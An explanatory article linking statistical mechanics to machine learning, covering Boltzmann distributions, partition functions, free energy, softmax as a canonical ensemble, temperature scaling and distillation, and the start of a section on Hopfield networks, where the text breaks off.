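# Statistical mechanics in machine learning: Boltzmann distributions, partition functions and softmax models

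## Energy, temperature and the partition function in physics

Statistical mechanics derives the bulk properties of matter, such as temperature, pressure and melting point, from probabilities over the arrangements of its microscopic parts. Its central formula is the Boltzmann distribution, which Ludwig Boltzmann wrote down for gases in 1868 and Josiah Willard Gibbs put into its general form in 1902. Under this formula, the probability of an arrangement falls exponentially with its energy, at a rate set by the temperature.

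Machine learning uses the Boltzmann distribution under several names. The softmax function, which turns a neural network's scores into probabilities, has the same form. Boltzmann machines, a kind of neural network from the 1980s, are named after the distribution, and the "temperature" setting that makes a chatbot's answers more or less varied plays the same role as temperature in the distribution's exponent. Machine learning has also borrowed the terms partition function, free energy, phase transition and grand canonical ensemble. Sometimes it borrowed the physicists' reasoning along with the notation, but not always. Telling which is the case takes some knowledge of what physicists derive and, more importantly, what they assume.

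A state, or microstate, is a complete description of a system at one moment. For a gas of n particles, it is a list of 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each particle. With around 10^23 particles, nobody can track the state, so physicists assign each state a probability and call the states together with their probabilities an ensemble. Each state x has an energy E(x). Logarithms here are natural, and Boltzmann's constant, which converts degrees into units of energy, is set to 1, so the temperature T has units of energy.

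### A small system in a large bath

The energy of an isolated system cannot change. The basic postulate of statistical mechanics is that all states with that energy are equally likely. Physicists call this uniform distribution the microcanonical ensemble. Merhav (2010), in *Information Theory and Statistical Physics*, gives two reasons for the postulate. Nothing in the available information favours some states over others, and the postulate agrees with Liouville's theorem, by which probability density stays constant along a system's path. Neither reason proves the postulate, so the derivation of the Boltzmann distribution has to assume it, along with the conservation of energy.

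Now put a small system in contact with a very large one, the heat bath, and let energy pass between them. The pair as a whole is isolated, with total energy E_tot, so the postulate applies to the pair. Suppose the small system is in one particular state x. The bath then holds the remaining energy, E_tot − E(x), and it can hold that energy in Ω(E_tot − E(x)) different ways, where Ω counts the bath's states. Every joint state is equally likely, so the probability of x is proportional to that count:

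P(x) ∝ Ω(E_tot − E(x)).

Since E(x) is tiny beside E_tot, a first-order expansion of the logarithm is enough:

log Ω(E_tot − E(x)) ≈ log Ω(E_tot) − E(x) · (d log Ω / dE).

The derivative on the right depends only on the bath, and physicists define it as 1/T. Temperature in this sense is a kind of exchange rate. One extra unit of energy multiplies the number of arrangements open to a cold bath by a large factor, and the number open to a hot bath by a small one. A state of the small system that draws a unit of energy out of a cold bath therefore costs the bath most of its arrangements, and that is why such states are rare. Exponentiating both sides, and dividing by a constant so that the probabilities add to one, gives the Boltzmann distribution:

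P(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(x)/T), summed over all states.

The sum Z that normalises the Boltzmann distribution is called the partition function. The canonical ensemble describes a system that exchanges energy but not particles with its surroundings, and so follows this distribution.

If the bath is not much larger than the system, the expansion that gives the Boltzmann form fails, and the form no longer holds (UC San Diego, *Statistical Ensembles*). A toy example shows the effect of bath size. A bath of M identical oscillators shares q indivisible units of energy, and the small system can take 0, 1 or 2 of them. The number of ways to share q units among M oscillators is the binomial coefficient "q + M − 1 choose q". With M = q = 1000, counting the bath's arrangements gives the three states relative weights of 1, 0.5003 and 0.2501. In a Boltzmann distribution the weight for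 two units is the square of the weight for one, here 0.2503, so the fit is very close. With M = q = 4 the weights are 1, 0.571 and 0.286, but the square is 0.327. The small system has no minimum size and can be a single atom, and the bath need not actually exist, since only its temperature appears in the final formula (Schwartz 2021, *Lecture 7*).

### The same formula from maximum entropy

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, reached the Boltzmann distribution with no bath in the argument at all. The starting point was Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which Jaynes, according to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, had come across as a graduate student in the Princeton library. Shannon measured the uncertainty in a distribution by its entropy,

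H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x),

which is zero when one state is certain and largest when all states are equally likely. Jaynes's principle is to choose, among all the distributions that agree with what one knows, the one with the highest entropy, because any other choice would build in information one does not have.

Suppose the only thing known is the mean energy, U. The task is to maximise H(P) subject to two constraints, that the probabilities add to one and that Σ P(x)E(x) = U. Attach a Lagrange multiplier to each, α to the sum and β to the mean energy, and set the derivative with respect to P(x) to zero:

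−log P(x) − 1 − α − βE(x) = 0.

Maximising entropy at a fixed mean energy gives P(x) proportional to exp(−βE(x)). Normalisation sets the constant in front to 1/Z, where Z is the partition function, and the required mean energy determines β. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum. Comparing this distribution with the heat-bath result gives β = 1/T.

Jaynes concluded that the rules of statistical mechanics hold "independently of any physical argument" and give the best estimates available from the information at hand, whether or not experiment agrees. Merhav is more cautious. In physics, the second law of thermodynamics supports the maximum-entropy principle, since the entropy of an isolated system rises to its maximum. Elsewhere, Merhav writes, the principle "becomes quite heuristic", though it has had enormous influence. Its weak point is that the calculation doesn't determine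 which quantities to hold fixed. Fixing the mean energy gives an exponential in the energy, while fixing the first and second moments of a real-valued quantity gives a Gaussian. The heat-bath derivation singles out energy because it is conserved, so whatever the small system gains, the bath loses. A field without a conserved quantity needs some other reason for its constraint.

Still, it is odd that such different arguments lead to the same distribution. *The Boltzmann distribution and the quantum-classical correspondence* (2017) adds another derivation, based on the requirement that quantum and classical physics correspond closely, and calls the Boltzmann probabilities "in a sense, overdetermined". It suggests that the arguments are not really independent, although nobody has yet identified the connection.

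### What the partition function contains

Z looks like bookkeeping, a number whose only job is to make probabilities add to one. But its logarithm, differentiated, yields most of what physicists want to know about a system. Treat Z as a function of β = 1/T. Then

d log Z / dβ = −Σ E(x) exp(−βE(x)) / Z = −⟨E⟩,

where ⟨E⟩ is the mean energy, and a further derivative gives the variance:

d² log Z / dβ² = ⟨E²⟩ − ⟨E⟩² = Var(E).

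The heat capacity C is the rate at which the mean energy rises with temperature. Since dβ/dT = −1/T², the chain rule gives

C = d⟨E⟩/dT = Var(E) / T².

A variance is never negative, so the heat capacity of a canonical ensemble is never negative either. Schwartz points out that one can find how a system responds to heating without heating it, by measuring how its energy fluctuates at a single temperature. The proof assumes that the energy E(x) of each state does not depend on T. If it does, the derivative has an extra term, which can be positive or negative.

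The free energy is F = −T log Z. Averaging −log P(x) = E(x)/T + log Z over the states gives H = ⟨E⟩/T + log Z, and so

F = ⟨E⟩ − T·H.

Physicists care about F because the difference in free energy between two equilibrium states at the same temperature is the least work needed to get from one to the other. The algebra does not depend on this physical meaning. The probabilities also do not depend on the choice of zero for energy, because adding a constant c to every E(x) multiplies every weight, and therefore Z, by exp(−c/T).

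For example, suppose a system has three states, with energies 0, 1 and 2. At T = 1 their weights exp(−E/T) are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. At T = 0.5 they are 1, 0.135 and 0.018.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 1.503 | 1.154 |
| Probability of energy 0 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Probability of energy 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Probability of energy 2 | 0.090 | 0.016 |
| Mean energy | 0.425 | 0.149 |
| Variance of energy | 0.424 | 0.159 |
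| Heat capacity | 0.424 | 0.634 |
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.441 |
| Free energy | −0.408 | −0.071 |

Halving the temperature squares the odds. The state of energy 0 is 2.7 times as likely as the state of energy 1 at T = 1, and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. Here Z is roughly the number of states the system is likely to occupy, and it would be 3 at infinite temperature and 1 at zero. Cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.5 reduces the variance of the energy but raises the heat capacity, which is the variance divided by T², because T² shrinks faster.

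At T = 1, the energy of this small system has a standard deviation of 0.65, which is larger than its mean. For an ideal gas of N particles in three dimensions, UC San Diego's notes imply a ratio of standard deviation to mean of √(2/(3N)), or about 3 parts in a trillion for 10^23 particles. Fluctuations this small are why physicists can treat a balloon of gas as having a single energy, even though the canonical ensemble allows any energy.

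### Systems that also exchange particles

The bath argument extends with little change to a system that trades particles as well as energy with its surroundings. Each state now has an energy E(x) and a particle number N(x), the bath keeps E_tot − E(x) and N_tot − N(x), and the expansion of log Ω needs a derivative in each direction. The derivative with respect to energy is 1/T, as before. Physicists write the derivative with respect to particle number as −μ/T and call μ the chemical potential. Expanding and normalising gives the grand canonical ensemble:

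P(x) = exp(−(E(x) − μN(x))/T) / Ξ.

Here Ξ, the grand partition function, is the sum of the numerator over all states for every particle number. Maximizing entropy with the mean particle number as an additional constraint gives the same distribution.

The chemical potential μ is defined with a minus sign by convention. The bath loses the N(x) particles that the system gains, so the two minus signs cancel and μN(x) enters the exponent with a plus. Raising μ therefore makes states with more particles more likely. Oregon State University's *Chemical potential and Gibbs distribution* (2020) proves that the mean particle number rises with μ at the rate Var(N)/T, using an argument similar to the one for heat capacity. Particles flow from high chemical potential to low, as heat flows from hot to cold. Schwartz notes that the convention usually makes μ negative, and calculates −0.39 electronvolts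 for air at room temperature.

The factor exp(μ/T) has its own name, the fugacity, usually written z. Every additional particle multiplies the weight of a state by z, so

Ξ = Σ z^N Z_N,

summed over N, where Z_N is the ordinary partition function of the system with exactly N particles. Among states of one given size, then, the probabilities are still Boltzmann probabilities. Only the division of probability between sizes is new.

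If a single level at energy 1 can hold any number of identical particles, N particles have energy N, and Ξ is a geometric series with ratio z·exp(−1/T). At T = 1 the mean number of particles is 1/(exp(1 − μ) − 1), which is 0.16 at μ = −1, 0.58 at μ = 0 and 1.54 at μ = 0.5. The mean grows without bound as μ approaches 1, and at μ = 1 the series diverges, so no distribution exists. The same divergence can occur in any model whose outputs have no maximum size, including a model of variable-length texts.

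### Free energy as a minimum

Jaynes's calculation holds the mean energy fixed and maximises entropy. More often one knows the temperature. The same calculation turned around gives the Gibbs variational principle: at temperature T, among all distributions Q over the states, the Boltzmann distribution P has the lowest value of

F(Q) = ⟨E⟩_Q − T·H(Q),

and that lowest value is −T log Z. To prove it, Merhav substitutes the Boltzmann formula into the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)), a measure of how far Q is from P that is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. The result is

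F(Q) = −T log Z + T·D(Q‖P).

In the three-state system at T = 1, the uniform distribution has a mean energy of 1 and an entropy of 1.099, so its free energy F is −0.099. A distribution that puts all its probability on the lowest state has zero energy and zero entropy, so its F is 0. The Boltzmann distribution has an F of −0.408. The other two values of F are higher by 0.309 and 0.408, which are the KL divergences of those two distributions from the Boltzmann distribution.

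So far every state has counted equally before its energy came in. Often that is wrong, because there is already a reference distribution R that the energies are supposed to reweight. The general principle puts the divergence from R in place of the entropy. The quantity to minimise is

⟨E⟩_Q + T·D(Q‖R),

and the minimiser is Q*(x) = R(x) exp(−E(x)/T) / Z_R, with Z_R = Σ R(x) exp(−E(x)/T). The minimum is −T log Z_R. If R is uniform over n states, D(Q‖R) equals log n − H(Q), and the earlier principle returns with a constant added. With R = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) on the three states and T = 1, the minimiser is (0.564, 0.207, 0.229). The state of energy 2 is now more likely than the state of energy 1, so lower energy means higher probability only relative to R.

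Mathematicians know this result as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes it as "essentially Gibbs' own principle" in modern terms, and *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* includes the proof that only the reweighted distribution attains the optimum. Textbooks often state the formula as an inequality. *Information from coincidences* (2026) keeps the leftover term, T·D(Q‖Q*) in the notation here, which makes the formula an exact equality for every Q. That term explains why a forecaster's regret, the excess of its loss over that of the best choice in hindsight, is far below the worst-case bounds in realistic cases.

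### Phase transitions and infinite size

Physicists define a phase transition as a singularity in the free energy, a value of the temperature or another parameter at which one of its derivatives jumps or diverges. When water boils, for example, its energy jumps at a definite temperature. A system with finitely many states has no such singularity, because its Z is a finite sum of positive exponentials that are smooth in T, so Z is never zero and its logarithm is also smooth. *Statistical Mechanics of Equilibrium and Nonequilibrium Phase Transitions* explains that the zeros of Z that produce a singularity appear only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of particles and the volume grow without bound at constant density.

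A toy system shows how a limit can make a kink. Give it one state of energy 0 and 2^N states of energy N. Then

Z = 1 + exp(N(log 2 − 1/T)).

The single low state dominates below T = 1/log 2, about 1.443, and the high states dominate above it because there are so many of them. For N = 10, raising T from 1.4 to 1.5 increases the mean energy divided by N from 0.45 to 0.57. For N = 1000, the same change increases it from less than a billionth to almost exactly 1. The curve is still smooth at every finite N, though it can be very steep. A corner appears only in the limit of (log Z)/N as N grows, which is 0 below the critical temperature and log 2 − 1/T above it.

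*Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) sets out four premises that cannot all be true: real systems are finite, they undergo phase transitions such as boiling, phase transitions require singularities, and finite systems have no singularities. One response is to treat the infinite system as a model, often a very accurate one, of the large finite system. *Less is Different* (2011) takes this approach, but concedes that the argument for needing the infinite limit "is not a rigorous theorem". *Phase Transition in Small System* describes another response, which is to look for definitions of phase transitions that apply directly to atomic nuclei and metal clusters.

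The dispute hardly matters for a kettle of water, where the rounding of the jump is far too small to see, but it matters a lot for a system of a few hundred units. In such a small system, a steep curve at one size is weak evidence of a phase transition, and a better test is whether the curve keeps steepening as the size grows. The no-singularity argument also requires Z to have finitely many terms. Even a single energy level can violate this condition. In the example before last, Ξ has infinitely many terms and diverges at μ = 1.

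### Three grades of correspondence

A machine-learning model with probabilities of Boltzmann form may share only the formula with a physical system, or it may share more. Sharing the formula alone means little, because any distribution without zero probabilities can be written in Boltzmann form by setting T = 1 and E(x) = −log P(x), which gives Z = 1. The formula is still useful because the identities for the derivatives of log Z are algebraic, so they hold wherever the energies stay fixed while the temperature varies. But the formula alone gives no reason to expect probabilities to depend exponentially on energy.

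A shared derivation supplies that reason, because the assumptions behind the formula then hold in both fields. One derivation assumes that a small system exchanges a conserved quantity with a large bath. Jaynes's derivation instead maximizes entropy under a constraint on a mean. It applies more widely because it assumes no physics, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence that the two fields have much in common, and the constraint still needs to be justified.

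A model can share with a physical system the process that produces the Boltzmann distribution, in which random moves carry the system towards the distribution and keep it there, as collisions do in a gas. The heat-bath derivation need not apply to such a model, since a programmer can write a simulation whose random steps settle into a Boltzmann distribution even though no energy is conserved. Equilibrium, the time taken to reach it, and getting stuck by cooling too fast have a literal meaning only where there is such a process. The variational principle does not give them one, because it identifies the Boltzmann distribution as the one with the lowest free energy but does not describe how a system reaches it. A program can compute the probabilities directly from the formula and obtain that minimum without gradually approaching it.

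## The softmax layer as a Boltzmann distribution

A neural network that sorts photographs into dogs, wolves and trucks finishes with three numbers, one for each class. These numbers, called logits, can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax layer turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T), summed over all classes j.

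Here z_k is the logit of class k, and T is 1 by default. Setting E_k = −z_k gives the Boltzmann distribution, with the denominator as the partition function Z. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe a softmax classifier in these terms, as a canonical ensemble with one state per class. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to energies of −2, −1 and 0. These are the energies of the three-state system in the previous section, all lowered by 2, so the probabilities at T = 1 are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

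The softmax layer differs from a gas in two practical ways. Its sum Z has only one term per class, so a computer can calculate it exactly. The classifier also computes a new set of energies, and a new Z, for every photograph, whereas a gas has a single energy function.

The name "softmax" dates from around 1990 and comes from John Bridle, who worked on speech recognition at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England. A network with a separate logistic unit for each class gives outputs between 0 and 1, but they need not add up to 1, as probabilities should when exactly one class is correct. Bridle's *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* proposed using the normalised exponential instead, which gives proper probabilities and keeps the ranking of the scores. He called it softmax because it is a differentiable version of the "winner-take-all" operation, which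 picks out the largest score. He also mentions that it is simple to build from transistors.

None of this involves thermodynamics. Bridle cites Boltzmann machines, but for their inventors' method of scoring errors, not for the exponential. A 1991 paper, *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, uses the physicists' symbol Z for the softmax denominator but describes the logits in statistical terms, as "unnormalised log probabilities".

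### Derivations that need no physics

Bridle chose the exponential for convenience, but several arguments lead to it from assumptions about choice, noise or data.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out a rule for random choices from a menu. For any item a in a smaller menu B contained in a menu A, Luce's choice axiom requires that the probability of choosing a from A equal the probability of choosing something in B from A, times the probability of choosing a when only B is on offer. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that this amounts to requiring that the odds of choosing tea over coffee, for example, be the same whatever else is on the menu.

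Softmax follows from fixing a reference option c and defining v(a) as the logarithm of the odds of a against c. The odds of a against b are the odds of a against c divided by the odds of b against c, which is exp(v(a) − v(b)). These odds are the same on every menu, so the probabilities on any menu are proportional to exp(v). This argument assumes that every option has positive probability. The same authors prove that, without this assumption, Luce's axiom gives a two-step rule that keeps only the best options and then applies softmax to them.

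Luce's axiom can fail. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter would presumably still drive half the time. But the axiom keeps the odds of car against red bus at one to one, so the car's share would drop to a third if the two buses were equally popular.

A different argument starts from noisy comparison. Give each option a score s, add independent random noise to each score, and pick the highest total. Let the noise follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Option a wins with a total of t if its own noise is t − s_a and every other total falls below t. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others gives

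exp(s_a) · exp(−t) · exp(−S·exp(−t)), where S = Σ exp(s_b) over all options.

Integrating over t leaves exp(s_a)/S, which is softmax. Multiplying the noise by T gives softmax at temperature T. So in this derivation the temperature sets the size of the chooser's errors, which have a standard deviation of about 1.28T.

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) proves that the Gumbel is the only noise distribution that reproduces Luce's rule for choices among three options, although other distributions also reproduce it for choices between two.

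The softmax can also be derived by maximizing entropy, as the Boltzmann distribution is in physics. The constraints are averages of features measured on the training examples, such as the average brightness of photographs labelled "wolf". By Jaynes's calculation, among all classifiers whose probabilities reproduce these averages, the one with the highest entropy is a softmax whose logits are weighted sums of the features. This result also depends on the choice of entropy. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show that replacing Shannon's entropy with certain alternatives gives power laws instead of exponentials. One such classifier is more robust to mislabelled examples.

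Softmax can also come straight out of Bayes' rule. Suppose the examples of each class form a Gaussian cloud around a centre m_k, with the same spread σ for all classes. The probability of class k given an input x is then proportional to

P(k) · exp(−|x − m_k|² / 2σ²),

where P(k) is how common the class is. Expand the square, and the term in |x|² is the same for every class and cancels. What remains is a softmax with logits m_k·x/σ² − |m_k|²/2σ² + log P(k), which are linear in x.

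If the classes are equally common, the energy here is proportional to the squared distance from the centre of the class. An experiment by Bridle suggests that this centre may not need to be a typical example of the class. The task, derived from speech data, had ten classes and two measurements per example. With each centre at the average of its class, the classifier got 68% of unseen examples right. When Bridle then trained the centres to tell the classes apart, they moved away from the averages and accuracy rose to 78%. In a companion chapter, *Probabilistic Interpretation of Feedforward Classification Network Outputs*, Bridle notes that such training can outperform class averages unless the Gaussian assumption is correct.

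### Does the formula predict anything?

Many derivations lead to the Boltzmann form, so finding that a distribution has it may not tell us much. As the previous section noted, one can write any distribution without zeros this way. A weather forecast of 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain has energies of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 at T = 1, but these energies add no information about the weather. *Statistical Characterization of Erratic and Chaotic Processes through Their Extrema I. Thermodynamics* (2026) ranks distributions by how natural a thermodynamic reading is. Models of magnets rank high because their formula starts from an energy. Distributions that fit only because someone has defined an "effective energy" rank lower.

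Physicists generally start with one given energy function and use it at any temperature, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) does. This is an empirical claim that could be false. It implies that if the odds between two states are 2.7 to 1 at T = 1, they must be 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5. If a laboratory measured 5 to 1 instead, physicists would conclude that the energies change with temperature or that the system is not in equilibrium. Halving T in a classifier also changes the odds from 2.7 to 7.4, but only because the program squares them, so no measurement could contradict the result.

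A softmax layer also does not meet the conditions of the heat-bath derivation. It has no bath and no conserved quantity, and a layer with three outputs is far from the limit of very large size that *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) lists among the assumptions.

*On the Temperature of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) extends the objection, questioning whether deriving energies from probabilities is a good starting point. It proposes calculating a system's temperature from changes in its energy and entropy. This helps only if the energy is defined independently. For a softmax with logits as energies, the calculation returns the T that the programmer set.

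The Boltzmann formula makes a testable claim whenever something other than the probabilities fixes the energies. In neuroscience, for example, researchers record a group of retinal neurons and measure only how often each one fires and how often each pair fires together. The maximum-entropy distribution with those averages is a Boltzmann distribution whose energy has one term per neuron and one per pair. For ten neurons that makes 55 parameters, while a full description of the 1,024 possible firing patterns needs 1,023, so the model could be badly wrong about the patterns. Yet *Cell biology* (2007) calls such models "surprisingly successful" at describing how retinal neurons respond to films of natural scenes, and *Colloquium* (2017) describes the same approach applied to flocks of birds and the immune system.

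Temperature can have empirical content in the same way. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) models choices under a deadline. Each option has a fixed value, and the deadline sets only the noise, which plays the part of T. Without any initial bias towards particular options, the model implies that if the log-odds of a over b are twice those of c over d at one deadline, they are twice as large at every deadline. Actual choices could violate this, so a single "energy function" for all temperatures is a hypothesis about people here, much as it is about matter in physics.

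Little of this applies to an ordinary classifier. If training brings the last layer to its optimum, its probabilities do reproduce the average features of each class in the training data, as the maximum-entropy argument requires. But the earlier layers learn those features during the same training, so the constraints are not independent of the energies they are supposed to determine.

### What the identity is good for

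The algebra of log Z does not care where the energies come from, so a classifier gets all of it for free. Training is the obvious case. The usual loss, the log-loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class c. At T = 1 that is E_c + log Z, and so for any parameter θ of the network

d(loss)/dθ = dE_c/dθ − Σ p(k) · dE_k/dθ.

The gradient is the difference between two averages, one over the data and one over the model's own distribution. Each training step lowers the energy of the right answer and raises the energies of all the answers in proportion to their current probabilities. Dai and Du derive the same formula for models of whole images, where the second average is very hard to compute, but in a classifier it is a short sum. With respect to the logits, the gradient reduces to Bridle's rule, output minus target. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and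 the middle class is correct, the derivatives are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090.

The negative free energy is T log Σ exp(z_k/T), which programmers call log-sum-exp. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (Lee-Jenkins, 2025) states the variational principle that softmax is the only distribution that maximises the mean logit plus T times the entropy, and that log-sum-exp is the maximum value. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1, the mean logit is 1.58 and the entropy is 0.83, so log-sum-exp is 2.41. Log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most T log K for K classes, so it serves as a smooth approximation to the largest logit.

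Lee-Jenkins incorrectly claims that the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, a simple flow on the probabilities that no real decoder runs, converges to softmax. Under that equation, the log-odds between two tokens change at a constant rate, (s_i − s_j)/T. Starting from equal probabilities, the flow passes through the softmax distribution at time 1 and continues toward giving the top token all the probability. To stop at softmax, it would need an extra entropy term.

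The identity also determines how temperature affects uncertainty. Mattei and Loureiro use the second derivative of log Z to show that the entropy of a softmax never falls as T rises. The derivative of the entropy with respect to T is the variance of the logits divided by T³. This result holds for each input separately, but the overall class proportions across inputs can become less even as T rises. Suppose that at T = 1 a classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for half of its inputs, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other half. The overall proportions are then 0.695 and 0.305, whereas near T = 0 they are 0.5 and 0.5. The entropy of whole texts, which a language model builds from many softmax steps, can also fall as T rises.

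### The free constant

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Luce's scores have the same freedom, and so does energy in physics, where the choice of zero is arbitrary. But a physicist chooses the zero once for the whole system, while a classifier has a separate free constant for each input. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for one photograph and 12, 11 and 10 for another give identical predictions, although their log-sum-exps are 2.41 and 12.41.

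*Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2020) defines a joint probability for an image x and a label y as exp(z_y(x))/Z, where Z sums over all images and all labels. Summing over labels gives the probability of the image itself, which is proportional to Σ_y exp(z_y(x)). Dividing the joint probability by the image's probability cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits leaves the softmax unchanged but changes the probability of the image. For example, adding 1 makes the image about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others.

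Training such a model requires images from the model's own distribution. The researchers drew these with Langevin dynamics, which takes small steps towards lower energy and adds random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 92.9% correctly, about three percentage points below an ordinary classifier of the same design. It could also generate images. Training was slow and unstable.

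*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) uses the additive constant in the logits to detect inputs unlike the training data, without retraining the classifier. The older method flags an input when its top softmax probability is low. The logarithm of that probability is the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits, so the constant cancels. Liu and colleagues instead flag inputs with a low log-sum-exp, which is a high free energy. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar images under the softmax score and 33% under the log-sum-exp score, averaged over six image collections.

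It isn't obvious why the energy score helps detect unfamiliar inputs, since adding the same constant to every logit changes the score but not the log-loss. Part of the answer may be that training happens to fix the constant. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, then shrinks that sum towards zero. The logits for any input therefore average roughly zero, and log-sum-exp mostly measures how far the largest ones are above that average. This can still differ from confidence. Logits of 4, 4 and −8 give a top probability of only 0.5 but a log-sum-exp of 4.7, while logits of 1.4, −0.7 and −0.7 give 0.8 and 1.6. An image halfway between a dog and a wolf is ambiguous but not unfamiliar, and the energy score correctly reflects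 that.

On this account, the energy score does not measure how probable an image is, so its advantage over the softmax score should vary, and it does. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared many detectors on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. It measured the chance that a detector ranks a familiar image above an unfamiliar one. For images very different from the training data, this was about 89% for the energy score and about 85% for the softmax score. For images similar to the training data but belonging to none of the known classes, it was about 76% for both. No detector did best in every test.

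### Temperature in distillation and calibration

Dividing the logits by T is also useful in practice. Pietsch's *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the name "temperature" as reflecting a "formal analogy with statistical mechanics", which is roughly right for the uses that follow. Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 6 for dog, 2 for wolf and −1 for truck.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
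|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.981 | 0.858 | 0.649 |
| Wolf | 0.018 | 0.116 | 0.239 |
| Truck | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.113 |
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.476 | 0.869 |

Distillation trains a small "student" network to copy a large "teacher". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that much of what a teacher has learned is in its small probabilities. Given a picture of a dog, for example, it might assign a small probability to "wolf" and a much smaller one to "truck". At T = 1 these probabilities are too small to affect the student's training much, but at T = 4 they are large enough to matter. The student therefore learns to match the teacher's probabilities with both networks at the same high T, and returns to T = 1 after training. In one test on handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors and a small network trained normally made 146. The same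 small network made 74 when it also learned from the teacher at T = 20.

At very high T, distillation reduces to training the student to match the teacher's logits. Since exp(z/T) is then close to 1 + z/T, the gradient for each logit becomes proportional to the difference between the student's logit and the teacher's, provided both sets average zero. The thermal analogy isn't needed to explain why this should work.

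A calibrated classifier that reports 98% confidence is right 98% of the time. Suppose 100 photographs held out of training all get the logits above, and 86 turn out to be dogs, 12 wolves and 2 trucks. At T = 1 the network's probabilities imply an average log-loss of 0.097, but the actual loss is 0.639. The actual loss is lowest at T = 1.96, where both losses are 0.463. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the two losses are always equal at the best T. They also note that if a classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, minimising the loss drives T to zero, which is dangerous when there are few examples.

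*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) made temperature scaling popular. It measured miscalibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For one network on a task with 100 classes, fitting T cut the gap from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits and fits about 10,000 parameters instead of one, increased it to 25.5%. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single multiplier to test whether the probabilities of a yes-or-no forecast varied too much or too little.

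Two results suggest that temperature is special here, as it is in physics. If a distribution has a single most likely class, then of all distributions with a given entropy, the closest to it in KL divergence is the same distribution at some other temperature. Temperature scaling is also the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes which class is most likely. But neither result implies that a network's errors should follow a single T. Mattei and Loureiro cite work showing that even in very simple cases the best correction is generally not linear, and they regard it as an open question why a single temperature works so well.

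## Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and attention

A softmax layer computes its probabilities from the Boltzmann formula. In the early 1980s several researchers built neural networks that borrowed more from physics, including the random moves that bring a physical system towards a Boltzmann distribution. Two of them, John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) links their networks to models of magnets, in which each atom is a "spin" that points up or down. A coupling between two spins sets whether their energy is lower when they point the same way or opposite ways.

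### Hopfield's memory

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether a large collection of simple neurons could work as a memory searchable by content. Given the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", such a memory should return the whole citation, and it should do so even if the name is misspelled.

The network has N units, and each is in state +1 or −1. (Hopfield wrote 0 and 1, but later theory mostly uses ±1.) A weight J_ij connects units i and j. One at a time, in random order, each unit adds up the weighted states of the others,

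h_i = Σ J_ij s_j, summed over j ≠ i,

and takes the sign of the result as its new state. The energy of a configuration s is

E(s) = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j, summed over all i ≠ j,

which is also the energy of the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet.

If the weights are symmetric (J_ij = J_ji), no update can raise this energy. The terms of E that contain s_i add up to −s_i·h_i. A unit stays as it is if it has the same sign as h_i, and flips if it has the opposite sign, which lowers this sum from |h_i| to −|h_i|. There are finitely many configurations, so the network eventually reaches one whose energy no single flip can lower.

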